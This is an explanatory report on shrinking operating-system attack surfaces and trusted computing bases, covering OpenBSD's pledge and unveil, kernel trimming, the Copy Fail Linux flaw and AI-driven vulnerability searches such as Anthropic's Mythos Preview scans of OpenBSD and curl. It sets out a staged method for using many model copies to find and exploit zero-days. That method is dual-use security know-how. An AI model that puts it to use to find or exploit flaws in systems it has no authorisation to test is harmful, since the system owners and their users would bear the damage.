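Huawei's engineers faced practical problems with HongMeng that the imaginary system in the 2018 study left out. Strict isolation made some common operations two to three times slower than on Linux. The engineers therefore let designers merge closely connected services, or relax the isolation between trusted ones, where speed matters most, but a flaw in a merged service can reach more of the system. Phones and cars also needed over 700 drivers, which would have taken an estimated 5,000 person-years to rewrite, so the engineers put existing Linux drivers in a separate container. As a result, HongMeng is less strictly divided than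 the system in the 2018 study, although designers can still separate services where security matters more.

Research on dividing up Linux itself supports the same conclusion. *BULKHEAD* (2024) analysed Linux vulnerabilities reported by Syzkaller, an automated testing tool, and found about 5.8% of them in the core kernel. That share is small, but similar to those of networking components with a bad reputation. Many schemes that isolate drivers still trust the core completely, so they would not limit the damage from those flaws.

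Engineers can also prevent many flaws without removing or dividing any code. One way is to use CHERI, a processor extension that attaches limits to every memory address a program uses, so that the hardware can stop the program from reaching beyond them. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 439 flaws in Linux and FreeBSD and found that CHERI would block 35% of them, or 61% if the kernel also cancelled access to memory it had freed. The CHERI version of FreeBSD does not yet cancel that access. Rewriting in Rust would have blocked 84% of a set of driver flaws from an earlier study, against 70% for CHERI with access to freed memory cancelled.

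Converting the FreeBSD kernel to CHERI took seven months, much less work than rewriting a kernel. Neither CHERI nor Rust fixes a driver that correctly implements the wrong rule, but isolation limits the damage from some such errors. The methods work well together.

### What a line count misses

Source lines are easy to count, and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) quotes the view that no available measure predicts error rates better. A line count can still mislead in several ways.

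**Code that does not run.** Drivers for absent hardware inflate Linux's line count, and one graphics driver has more than 5.9 million lines, according to the same work. Programs also use only part of the code that is present. *Quantifiable Run-time Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (Kurmus, Dechand and Kapitza, 2014) found that up to 90% of kernel functions were unnecessary for the system calls of a typical network service. An attacker who takes over the service can still try to reach the unused functions, so they remain a risk unless something blocks access to them. The paper's tool records which functions an application uses and restricts the others.

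Ten thousand lines of microkernel may need more attention from reviewers than ten thousand lines of an ordinary driver, because microkernels contain a lot of code that is hard to check. For example, code that decides which program may use a piece of memory is harder to check than the same amount of code that copies settings from one place to another. Heiser also notes that seL4's functions depend heavily on each other, so a reviewer cannot easily check one part alone.

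*Lock-in-Pop* (Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, 2017) recorded which lines of the Linux kernel ran while two students used popular programs and did their everyday work. These lines made up 12.4% of the kernel but contained only one of the 40 severe bugs in the study, compared with about five if the bugs had been spread evenly. This is probably because people notice and fix bugs in code that runs all the time. The age of the code and whether it belonged to a driver were much weaker guides to where the bugs were.

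The differences between projects are larger still. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues estimated that an average of 3.86 vulnerabilities per million lines remained at a given time in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have audited all its code by hand, and 45.94 in the Firefox browser. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++, and 0.2 per million lines of its Rust. The table applies these rates to the two kernel sizes used earlier.

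| Source of the rate | Flaws per million lines | Expected in 10,000 lines | Chance of at least one in 10,000 lines | Expected in 25 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, C and C++ | about 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 25,000 |
| Firefox | 45.94 | 0.46 | 37% | about 1,150 |
| Illustration above (1% of bugs) | 10 to 30 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10% to 26% | 250 to 750 |
| OpenBSD | 3.86 | 0.04 | 4% | about 97 |
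| Android, Rust | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 5 |

If both kernels have the same number of flaws per line, the smaller one has far fewer flaws. But code quality can matter more than size. At Android's rates, 25 million lines of Rust would contain about 5 memory-safety flaws, while 10,000 lines of C or C++ would contain about 10.

The table gives only a rough idea of scale because its rates were counted in different ways. The Android figures include only memory-related flaws. The Rust figure depends on a single flaw in about 5 million lines of fairly new code, and Google fixed that flaw before release. A low count can also mean either that the code is good or that few people have searched it. Shi and colleagues warn that Firefox has more users than OpenBSD and so probably attracts more people looking for vulnerabilities.

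Flaw density is also unreliable for very small components. In OpenBSD, the component with the highest density was the small program that lets a user switch to another account. A single flaw in 500 lines gives a rate of 2,000 per million lines, which is little evidence of how carefully the code was written.

Designers can make a TCB look smaller by leaving code it relies on out of the count. *MicroHasTEE* (2026), a system for running programs in the protected area of a small processor, depends on a compiler, a C library, a linker and an assembler, but its published count omits all four "for the sake of presentation". *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) reports a TCB of 40,000 to 60,000 lines for a system that checks computations on encrypted data. That figure excludes some highly privileged firmware, the processor's internal code and a security chip, because their code is not public. Both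 works disclose the omissions, but a reader who compares only the headline numbers will miss them.

*3 key considerations for your trusted compute base*, an article by a security architect, describes a worse case. A colleague of the architect said a project had reduced its TCB to one tiny, carefully checked component. But the component ran with a complete Linux distribution that was no more trustworthy than before. If security still depended on that Linux system, the project had redefined its TCB without making it smaller.

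### Better measures

Several researchers have tried to measure the code that actually matters on a running machine:

- **Compiled code.** *KASR* (2018) describes a metric that counts only the source lines compiled into the running kernel, and uses a count of executable instructions instead. That also works when the source code is unavailable.
- **Linked code.** *safeL4* (2026), a small operating system written in Rust, counts all the code that ends up in the final program, including libraries. In the Rust systems it compares, Rust's own core libraries make up a large part of the trusted code, which a count of the project's own lines would miss. It also reports unsafe lines separately: 1,765 of the microkernel's 11,688. Even so, *safeL4* warns that neither source lines nor linked code fully represents the TCB.
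- **Executed code.** Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, used code coverage, a record of which lines run during a task, to compare two systems for isolating cloud workloads. The result depends on the chosen tasks, and an attacker may deliberately use code that ordinary tasks never touch.
- **Attack surface.** *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes a score that covers the functions an attacker can call, the channels they can use and the data they can supply. Each one contributes its potential for damage divided by the effort of getting access. A function that runs with full privilege and accepts anonymous requests therefore scores higher than the same function behind an administrator's login. Someone has to choose the values for damage and effort, so the result is only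 as good as those choices.

Improving one metric can worsen another. *3 key considerations for your trusted compute base* gives the example of a designer who offers fewer functions but makes each accept more parameters. The interface looks smaller, but an attacker can supply just as much input.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) used six measures to compare five products that run AI-written code. The measures were the host's attack surface, information leaks, how well each product combines with other defences, past vulnerabilities, the speed of security updates and the amount of automated testing. They found that no single measure was enough to judge a product. A buyer comparing sandboxes would learn more from those six results than from a line count, especially if the seller also listed everything the count left out.

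## How does a minimal-by-default operating system shrink the attack surface?

A minimal-by-default operating system gives an attacker less to work with, because its developers remove or switch off whatever most machines do not need. They do this in four ways:

- They leave network services off until an administrator turns them on.
- They leave features out when they build the system, so the code is not there at all.
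- They make each running program give up powers it no longer needs.
- They ship the system as a fixed image with no shell (the program that runs typed commands) and no package manager (the tool that installs software).

Leaving a feature out of the kernel shrinks both the TCB and the attack surface, while switching off a service mainly shrinks the attack surface. A program that gives up its privileges can also stop being part of the TCB for some policies. For example, it cannot leak model weights if the kernel no longer lets it open the weights file. Removing the shell doesn't make the kernel smaller, but it leaves an intruder with fewer tools.

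### Services that start switched off

OpenBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, is the best-known system built on these ideas. Its security page says that the developers ship it with all non-essential services disabled. A new administrator has to find out how to enable each one, and is likely to learn about its risks along the way.

In November 2026, OpenBSD released a fix for version 7.9 for a bug that let an attacker who had not logged in crash isakmpd, a program that negotiates keys for encrypted network links (OpenBSD, 2026). OpenBSD does not start isakmpd unless an administrator enables it, so a standard installation was not exposed.

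OpenBSD (2026) claimed in its May 2026 announcement of version 7.9 that the system had had "only two remote holes in the default install" in over three decades. The critical website isopenbsdsecu.re objects that this counts only flaws that let an outsider run code without logging in. It leaves out crashes, flaws that local users can exploit, and flaws in software that is off by default. The isakmpd flaw would be excluded for two of those reasons. The record is also of limited use to someone running an AI service, who has to install and enable at least one large network program that is not in the default installation.

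### How a program gives up its powers

Privilege separation divides a program into processes with different powers. OpenBSD's `file` command, which identifies the type of data in a file, has to read data from strangers, and a malicious file could exploit a bug in the code that reads it. According to OpenBSD's slides, a parent process opens the file and passes it to a child process, which examines it in a confined environment. An attacker who takes over the child does not get the parent's powers. OpenBSD also separates privileges in services. Version 8.0, released in October 2026, split the privileged and unprivileged parts of the logging service into separate programs (rueda, 2026, *OpenBSD 8.0 Released*).

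The first version of the new `file` command needed 300 lines of code to confine the child process with an older tool. The developers disliked that tool so much that they wrote pledge, which lets a program give the kernel, in one line, a list of the kinds of operation it will still need. Each kind has a keyword, called a promise, such as `stdio` for basic operations, `rpath` for reading files and `inet` for the internet. A companion call, unveil, limits which files are visible to a program and whether it may read, write, execute or create them.

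Suppose a small server sends public documents to anyone who asks. It could use the two calls like this:

1. The server starts, reads its settings and opens the network port on which it will listen.
2. It calls unveil on the documents directory, with permission only to read. The rest of the file system now appears not to exist.
3. It calls pledge with the promises `stdio`, `rpath` and `inet`. It leaves out the promise for using unveil, so it cannot reveal any more directories.
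4. It begins to answer requests, and an attacker exploits a memory error to take control of it.
5. The attacker tries to open a shell. That requires promises for starting other programs, which the server did not make, so the kernel kills the server.
6. On another attempt, the attacker looks for the password file, and the kernel replies that there is no such file.

The fifth step follows an example from the programmer bsdb0y, whose small program promised only `stdio` and `inet`. The attacker cannot regain the abilities the program gave up because, according to OpenBSD's manual, a later call to pledge can only reduce them. A program can therefore make broad promises while it starts up and narrower ones afterwards. It can also use a second list of promises to limit any programs it starts, as the documentation on RubyDoc.info illustrates.

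An attacker who hijacks a server still has every power the server kept. Hacklines' *pledge() and unveil() in SerenityOS*, a post by a developer of another operating system, notes that an OpenBSD server that only accepts internet connections must keep the `inet` promise, which also allows it to make outgoing ones. SerenityOS copied `pledge()` and `unveil()` but added a narrower promise for accepting connections. Even the narrower promise would not stop a hijacked inference program from sending out model weights in its answers.

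These protections depend on each program's developer adopting them. Linux's similar feature, seccomp, restricts individual system calls. In *evolution of seccomp*, Kees Cook (2015) notes that it is more fine-grained than pledge and that programs have to opt in to either. OpenBSD's simple calls make opting in easier. According to OpenBSD's slides on unveil, about 40 programs in the base system already used it before its release, many with a single short line.

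The code that confines programs is also part of the TCB. Cybersecurity Help's *Local denial of service in OpenBSD* (February 2026) reported a timing error in pledge's checks that a local user could exploit to cause a denial of service.

### Reading the code that remains

According to OpenBSD's security page, a team of six to twelve developers has also continually read through every critical component, file by file, since the summer of 1996. They look for ordinary programming mistakes and fix them without working out whether an attacker could exploit them. OpenBSD's 2002 slide *Code Audited for Errors* explains that deciding whether a bug is exploitable takes time the auditor could use to fix the next one.

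The developers sometimes learned months after fixing a bug that it was a security hole. In other cases, an attack needed several flaws in a row and failed because they had already fixed one of them. Several people with different skills may read the same file, and when someone discovers a new kind of mistake, the developers go back over code they have already audited.

The audit was most intense for about a year, from late 1996 to mid-1997, when the team fixed thousands of security issues. After that they found fewer problems, and these were more obscure. This is the project's own account, and nobody has tested the effect of auditing by comparing an audited copy of a system with an unaudited one. But the account fits the low density of vulnerabilities that Shi, Zou and colleagues estimated for OpenBSD.

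OpenBSD's development process has weaknesses. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Development practises* criticises the project for having no system that automatically builds and tests each change, no bug tracker and no mandatory public review. Version 7.9 received 42 numbered fixes within six months of its release, though some concern reliability rather than security. Plura's *OpenBSD 7.9* reports that the release also fixed a flaw that AI had found.

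Some of OpenBSD's code comes from other projects. The OpenBSD 8.0 release notes (OpenBSD, 2026) list graphics drivers updated to match Linux 6.18.53. Graphics drivers are among the largest parts of Linux, and a dozen people would struggle to read them as closely as the rest of a small system. OpenBSD is also a poor fit for machines that run large models, because NVIDIA does not release its GPU computing software for it. It could still run a gateway or firewall in front of those machines.

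### Trimming Linux to one job

A company that distributes Linux does not know what its customers will do with it, so it switches on almost every feature. An operator who knows what a server is for can build a smaller kernel from the same source code, but has to choose among more than 11,000 configuration options.

Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, automated the choice. Their tool works in four stages:

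1. It records which kernel functions run while the server does its normal work.
2. It traces those functions back to lines of source code.
3. It turns the rules about which options enable which lines, and which options need each other, into one large logical formula.
4. A solver finds a configuration that satisfies the formula, and the operator compiles a kernel from it.

They tried the tool on a web server and on a workstation that shared files over a network, both running Ubuntu 12.04. For the web server, about ten minutes of recording was enough to find every option the tool could detect. Building the configuration and compiling the kernel then took about four minutes.

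| Measure | Ubuntu's kernel | Web server | File-sharing workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files compiled | 8,670 | 1,121 | 1,423 |
| Lines of code, including loadable modules | 6.1 million | 0.9 million | 1.1 million |
| Lines that an unprivileged local program could reach | 2.4 to 2.5 million | 0.43 million | 0.55 million |
| Functions with a known past vulnerability | 848 | 338 | 429 |

Kurmus and colleagues found that trimming the kernel reduced its attack surface by about 50% to 85% across all their measures. Trimming also removed a rarely used type of network connection in which a 2010 flaw had let ordinary users take over the machine. The trimmed kernels ran about as fast as the original, and a security scan of the web server gave much the same results on both.

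Removing code eliminated a smaller share of past vulnerabilities than of lines of code. For the web server, about 1% of the functions that were kept had a known vulnerability, compared with about 0.3% of those removed. Kurmus and colleagues suspect that this is because people look harder for flaws in popular code. If so, the removed code contained more undiscovered flaws than its record suggests, and removing it was more beneficial than the vulnerability count implies. *Lock-in-Pop* supports their view, as it found few severe bugs in the parts of Linux that run every day.

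They also compared trimming with a perfect version of another defence, which isolates the kernel's loadable modules so that flaws in them can do no harm. Even with that defence, an unprivileged program could reach about 2.1 million lines of kernel code, roughly four times as many as in the trimmed kernels. Ubuntu compiles many features into the main kernel, where isolating modules has no effect. A microkernel would move most of those features out too, so this result does not count against microkernels.

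Trimming can also remove too much. The recording missed eight options that the kernels needed, and the researchers had to add them by hand. It could also miss a feature that the server needs only in unusual situations, such as restoring a backup from a different kind of disk. The operator has to repeat the work when the kernel changes.

Tools that block unneeded kernel functions at run time can tailor the restrictions to each program, but Kurmus and colleagues warn that these tools add code, with unexpected effects and possibly new defects. Changing the kernel's configuration adds no code, though it might expose an old bug that the usual configuration hid.

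Trimming the operating system works best on a machine with a predictable job, such as a server that runs one inference program. A sandbox for AI agents is harder to trim because an agent may install software that nobody anticipated, so the sandbox's designers have to decide in advance which kernel features agents can do without.

### Copy Fail

A Linux flaw disclosed on 29 April 2026 tested such decisions. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) notes that a researcher at the security company Theori found it using AI-assisted analysis. The flaw was in part of AF_ALG, an interface that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's cryptographic code. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation*, anyone with a local account could exploit the flaw to gain administrator rights.

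The Copy Fail flaw was in every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built since 2017, according to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026). The day after the disclosure, CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for the EU's institutions, knew of no distribution that had shipped a fix.

Few machines needed the kernel feature AF_ALG. The kernel developer Eric Biggers called it a "massive, largely pointless attack surface" in an email that Obenour (2026) quotes in *CVE-2026-31431*, since programs can use ordinary cryptographic libraries without involving the kernel. Biggers (2026) later explained in *CVE-2026-31431* that the kernel's own uses of cryptography, such as encrypted network links, keep working without AF_ALG. CERT-EU found that administrators could switch off the faulty module without breaking standard disk encryption or remote login.

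General-purpose distributions kept AF_ALG because a few programs use it, including one that manages Wi-Fi connections, so the code was also on servers that never run those programs. Linux developers have a rule against breaking programs that already work, and Biggers said users would invoke that rule if anyone simply removed AF_ALG. The developers had not even managed to remove MD4, a long-obsolete algorithm, because the same Wi-Fi program needs it.

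Srnka (2026) writes in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for AI agents, builds its own minimal kernels and never enabled the vulnerable feature, because agents do not need it. Each sandbox also runs in its own microVM, a virtual machine with very few virtual devices. Even if the feature had been present, an attacker who took over one sandbox's kernel would have needed a second flaw to reach the host. Containers lack this second barrier because they share the host's kernel.

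Srnka has a product to sell, but the reasoning is sound, because an attacker cannot exploit code that isn't in the kernel. Leaving the feature out also protected those kernels before anyone knew about the flaw and could patch it.

A related flaw, Fragnesia, followed Copy Fail within weeks. Amazon's own Linux distribution was vulnerable to Copy Fail but not to Fragnesia, because it does not include the affected module, according to AWS's *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report via ESP-in-TCP in the Linux Kernel (CVE-2026-46300)*. Operators cannot predict which omission will matter, so they gain most by leaving out everything they can.

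### Fixed images and unikernels

Talos is a minimal Linux distribution for servers that run containers. It has no shell, and administrators control it through a network interface that accepts a fixed set of requests. Apple stripped down the operating system of its Private Cloud Compute servers in a similar way. Administrators update such a system by replacing the whole image instead of changing individual programs, but they can't log in to investigate a fault directly or install a diagnostic tool when they need one.

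Copy Fail showed that a minimal image can still contain a vulnerable kernel. Sidero Labs, the company behind Talos, acknowledged in *Exploit Fail* that the Talos kernel had the flaw and told customers to upgrade. The published attack script could not run directly on Talos, which has no Python interpreter or interactive users. But containers bring their own programs, and a malicious container could still have tampered with another that had broad privileges on the host.

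Sidero Labs released fixed versions before the disclosure as part of its regular updates, and plans to leave the feature out by default. Amazon's minimal container operating system, Bottlerocket, also needed patches for Copy Fail and a second group of related flaws, according to AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026).

Talos's trimmed kernel also helped against a 2022 kernel flaw. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, ordinary containers could not exploit the flaw because the Talos developers had disabled a feature that an attacker would have needed.

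A unikernel takes minimalism further by linking one application with libraries that supply only the operating-system functions it uses, such as networking. The resulting program starts directly in a virtual machine, without a separate general-purpose operating system. MirageOS, for example, builds unikernels in OCaml, a memory-safe language. An attacker who breaks in finds no shell, other users or unneeded drivers.

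In exchange, most unikernels give up the boundary between the application and the kernel. Everything runs with the same privilege, so a flaw in the application can give an attacker control of the entire virtual machine. This matters little if the virtual machine holds only that application and the hypervisor isolates it from everything else. Running existing software is a bigger obstacle, because many programs expect to start other programs or to use Linux features that a unikernel lacks. An inference program would also need a GPU driver that works without Linux.

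### What stays in the kernel keeps its full powers

The trimmed web-server kernel in the 2013 study still had about 900,000 lines, all running with full privilege. At the illustrative rate of 10 to 30 exploitable bugs per million lines, it would contain 9 to 27 such bugs, compared with about 60 to 180 in the original Ubuntu kernel.

Some of the remaining code also can't be removed. *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a memory error in Linux's code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Anthropic had used the flaw to run commands with administrator rights on servers that use multipath TCP, an extension that spreads one connection over several routes. An operator can build a kernel without that extension, but a server that answers requests over the internet usually needs TCP itself. In a monolithic kernel,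 a mistake in the TCP code can expose the rest of the machine, however little other code the operator has kept.

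## Is a small, well-reviewed codebase safe now that AI searches for flaws?

A small, well-reviewed codebase is safer than most, but it still has flaws, and AI now finds some that people missed for decades. Review cannot show that no flaws remain, because reviewers can overlook them. Attackers were likely to overlook them too, but now anyone with a capable model can repeat the review thousands of times.

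### What Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release to the public. About 50 organisations got access first, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they used the model to look for zero-days, flaws that a program's maintainers do not know about:

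1. The model ranks each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file that processes data from the internet ranks high, and a file that only defines constants ranks low.
2. The researchers start many copies of the model, beginning with the highest-ranked files. Each copy works in a container without internet access and concentrates on a different file.
3. Each copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a demonstration.
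4. Another copy reads the reports and discards those that are wrong or trivial.
5. Human experts check the most serious reports before they go to the maintainers.

The researchers ran this search about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, which starts few services by default and whose developers have audited its code since 1996. The most serious flaw the researchers found was a 27-year-old mistake in the TCP code that let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections. The developers had added that code in 1998, after the most intense year of their audit, but they and everyone else had decades to notice the mistake.

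The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

If an OpenBSD firewall stood in front of a server holding model weights, an attacker could have used the flaw to cut the server off from the network, but not to read the weights.

Carlini and colleagues also found a memory error in a VMM written in a memory-safe language and used by cloud providers. The error was in code marked as unsafe. It let a malicious guest write outside its own memory, into that of the VMM's process on the host. A guest could easily crash the VMM this way, but Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit that did more.

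Anthropic did not name the VMM because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. It was very probably Firecracker, Amazon's open-source VMM for microVMs, which is written in Rust. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, AWS disclosed a Firecracker flaw with the same effect in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), thanked Anthropic for reporting it and listed two fixed versions. Anthropic (2026) lists the Firecracker flaw on its public dashboard of disclosed vulnerabilities, but does not connect it to the unnamed VMM.

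AWS warned that an attacker might be able to run code on the host, though only under extra conditions such as a custom guest kernel. The flaw was in an optional feature that is off by default, and no AWS service was affected. Edera, a container security company, argues from this case in *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* that AI will explore even the most minimal VMM faster than people can audit and patch it. The case is mild, though the prediction may be right. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported a worse flaw in the far larger Linux kernel, one that gave guests administrator rights on the host.

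### Did review make a difference?

Anthropic searched other operating systems with the same method, so the results allow a rough comparison.

| System | Search effort | Worst outcome in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | About 1,000 runs | An outsider can crash the machine |
| Linux | Several thousand runs | An ordinary user can gain administrator rights |
| FreeBSD | Several hours, over hundreds of files | An outsider can take full control of a machine that runs a common file-sharing service |

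OpenBSD did best, as one would expect if auditing and leaving out code both help. But the searches differed in length, and the outcomes also depend on defences that make flaws harder to exploit. According to Anthropic, the model found many memory errors in Linux that an outsider could reach, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any remotely. In FreeBSD, the usual defences happened not to cover the faulty code.

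The OpenBSD flaw also seems to have been harder to find. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that researchers at AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, found the FreeBSD flaw again with much cheaper models but did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw that way.

If an attempt to build an exploit fails, a later one may still succeed. In April, Mythos Preview could not exploit Linux remotely, but by October Anthropic had done so with the TCP flaw from the previous section. The VMM's users should likewise treat "no working exploit" as a result for one model at one time.

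### The curl case

curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, offers a longer record than any of these. It has 176,000 lines of C, about a fifth of the size of the trimmed web-server kernel in the previous section. In May 2026, its lead developer described the results of a Mythos Preview scan that someone else had run for the project. Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that the model claimed five confirmed vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that the documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

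The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", since earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, between 200 and 300 over the previous eight to ten months. He also pointed out that those tools were used first, when there were easier bugs to find. The code had also been through years of automated testing and several paid audits. He still considered AI tools much better than older code analysers and warned that any project that had not used them would probably find a huge number of flaws.

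It would have been reasonable to conclude in May that curl was nearly clean. But the number of confirmed flaws then rose sharply:

- The June release had 18 vulnerabilities to announce, a record for the project, according to AISLE (2026), which found six of them.
- The October release fixed 22. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, explained that the project had brought the release forward because one of these flaws was "rather significant".
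- Ten days later, the project had confirmed 13 more, as Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*, told his readers.

These add up to 53 confirmed vulnerabilities in less than six months, including the one from Mythos Preview, compared with 188 in the project's history before that. AISLE says Stenberg's post about the single finding set off a wave of research, so many more people were searching the code, and they had good tools. The code itself had not suddenly become worse. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that AISLE's engineers alone account for 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person.

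Older estimates of how many flaws reviewed code contains may have been low partly because earlier searches were less thorough. The 53 flaws amount to about 300 per million lines. Shi, Zou and colleagues estimated about 4 per million for OpenBSD and 46 for Firefox, though projects define vulnerabilities differently.

### Many findings, few of them serious

Most of what AI finds in curl is minor. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects emailed curl 45 vulnerability reports, rating 44 low severity and one medium. The maintainers concluded that five were vulnerabilities, all low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). An earlier week-long review by the security company Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI, produced 22 issues. The project had confirmed one of them as a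 vulnerability when *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) was published.

In three AI-assisted reviews, the maintainers confirmed 7 of 72 reported issues as vulnerabilities, or about 10%. This is far below the 94% of reviewed findings that outside security firms have confirmed for Anthropic across all projects, mostly because the two rates count different things. In the November batch, 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real defect, but the maintainers judged that most of these defects did not threaten security. They had also recently raised their threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the recent counts would be higher under the old standard.

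A long list of low-severity findings is weak evidence of either danger or safety. It suggests review has removed most of the flaws an attacker would want, but the serious flaw that prompted curl's early October release had survived the same review as the minor ones. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues estimate that they found over a thousand critical vulnerabilities across the open-source projects they scanned, if their experts' checks of the first 198 reports are representative. Few of those projects have had as much scrutiny as curl.

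### Does cheap searching favour small systems?

The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi argues that defenders should concentrate on reducing attack surface and TCBs, because if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to discover and exploit, unnecessary attack surface becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. Unmitigated Risk, which quotes this argument, adds that organisations used to put off removing unneeded code and privileges because the danger on any given day was low, but a clean-up that could once wait five years may now be too late in six months.

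The earlier illustrative rate of 10 to 30 exploitable flaws per million lines shows how this would work. Suppose attackers find each exploitable flaw with probability *q* in a given year and nobody fixes any. If the system has *n* flaws, the chance that attackers find at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table compares a small kernel, the trimmed Linux kernel from the previous section and a full Linux kernel.

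| Kernel | Attackers find 1% of flaws | Attackers find 10% | Attackers find all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 0.1% to 0.3% | 1% to 3% | 10% to 26% |
| 900,000 lines | 9% to 24% | 61% to 94% | almost 100% |
| 25 million lines | 92% to 99.9% | almost 100% | 100% |

A tenfold improvement in searching makes little difference to the full kernel, because attackers could probably already break it. It matters most for the trimmed kernel, which goes from fairly safe to probably broken. The small kernel becomes ten times riskier, but its risk was very low to begin with. Even if attackers find every exploitable flaw, it has a 74% to 90% chance of surviving, because that is the chance that it has none. On these assumptions, Dai Zovi is right, but a moderate reduction in code adds less security than it used to, and a drastic one adds more.

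The table leaves out defenders, who can use the same tools. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now routinely use them to test important open-source software. Defenders can also search new code for flaws before releasing it, when attackers have not yet seen it. The curl project already uses AI tools to review proposed changes.

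A defender such as a large company could afford to search even a large system for flaws, but so could a criminal group or an intelligence agency. At the OpenBSD rate of under $20 a run, ten runs on each of the 8,670 source files in Ubuntu's 2012-era kernel would cost at most about $1.7 million. The same search would cost at most about $220,000 for the trimmed web-server kernel and $10,000 for a microkernel with 50 files.

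Defenders would have to find and fix 2,499 of every 2,500 exploitable flaws in the 25-million-line kernel to bring it down to the same expected number as the 10,000-line kernel. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect the transition to be "fraught", and think attackers could have the advantage in the short term. Defenders can make large systems considerably safer, but nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests that those systems will soon be as safe as small ones.

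### Searching until the findings stop

Stenberg hopes to have AI scan curl repeatedly until the tools "truly stop finding new problems". A small codebase suits this approach best because each scan is quick and a component with one fixed job needs few changes. Every change can introduce a new flaw, and the code of a large, busy project would always have changed since the last scan.

curl has not reached that point, despite having fewer than 200,000 lines. Nor had OpenBSD after 1,000 runs, which were still producing dozens of findings. It remains plausible for a program of 10,000 lines, but none of these searches tried it.

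If the findings did stop, the owners could put an upper limit on the chance that another run would find a flaw. Suppose each run has the same small chance *p* of finding one, independently of the others. After 1,000 runs with no findings, the owners could be 95% confident that *p* is below about 0.3%, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. But if *p* were 0.3%, an attacker who paid for another 1,000 runs would have a 95% chance of finding a flaw. To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance was at most 5%, the owners would need about 58,000 runs with no findings, nearly 60 times as many runs as the attacker. At $20 each, that would cost about $1.2 million.

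The calculation assumes that the attacker searches the same way as the defender. But runs of one model miss the same kinds of flaws, and another model or a better prompt may find them. Mythos Preview's scan of curl found only one vulnerability, which was not a memory-safety flaw, and people using other tools then found dozens. A long series of searches that find nothing is therefore evidence that the defender's current tools will find little more, but weaker evidence about next year's tools.

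Comparing two independent searches can give a better estimate of how many flaws remain. If each finds 20 flaws and they have 10 in common, the standard estimate is a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40 flaws. Together the searches have found 30, so about 10 remain. But two teams that use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither model can recognise. A formal proof, by contrast, covers every case that its mathematical specification describes, including those nobody thought to try.

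### The burden of patching

Finding a flaw protects users only after maintainers fix it and operators install the fix. Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to triage, report and patch flaws. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) relayed figures to a security mailing list showing that Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source projects by 22 May 2026 and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes. The share with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had nearly tripled, to about 4,460. Some reports may be false positives, since Anthropic sent more than half to maintainers without an outside check.

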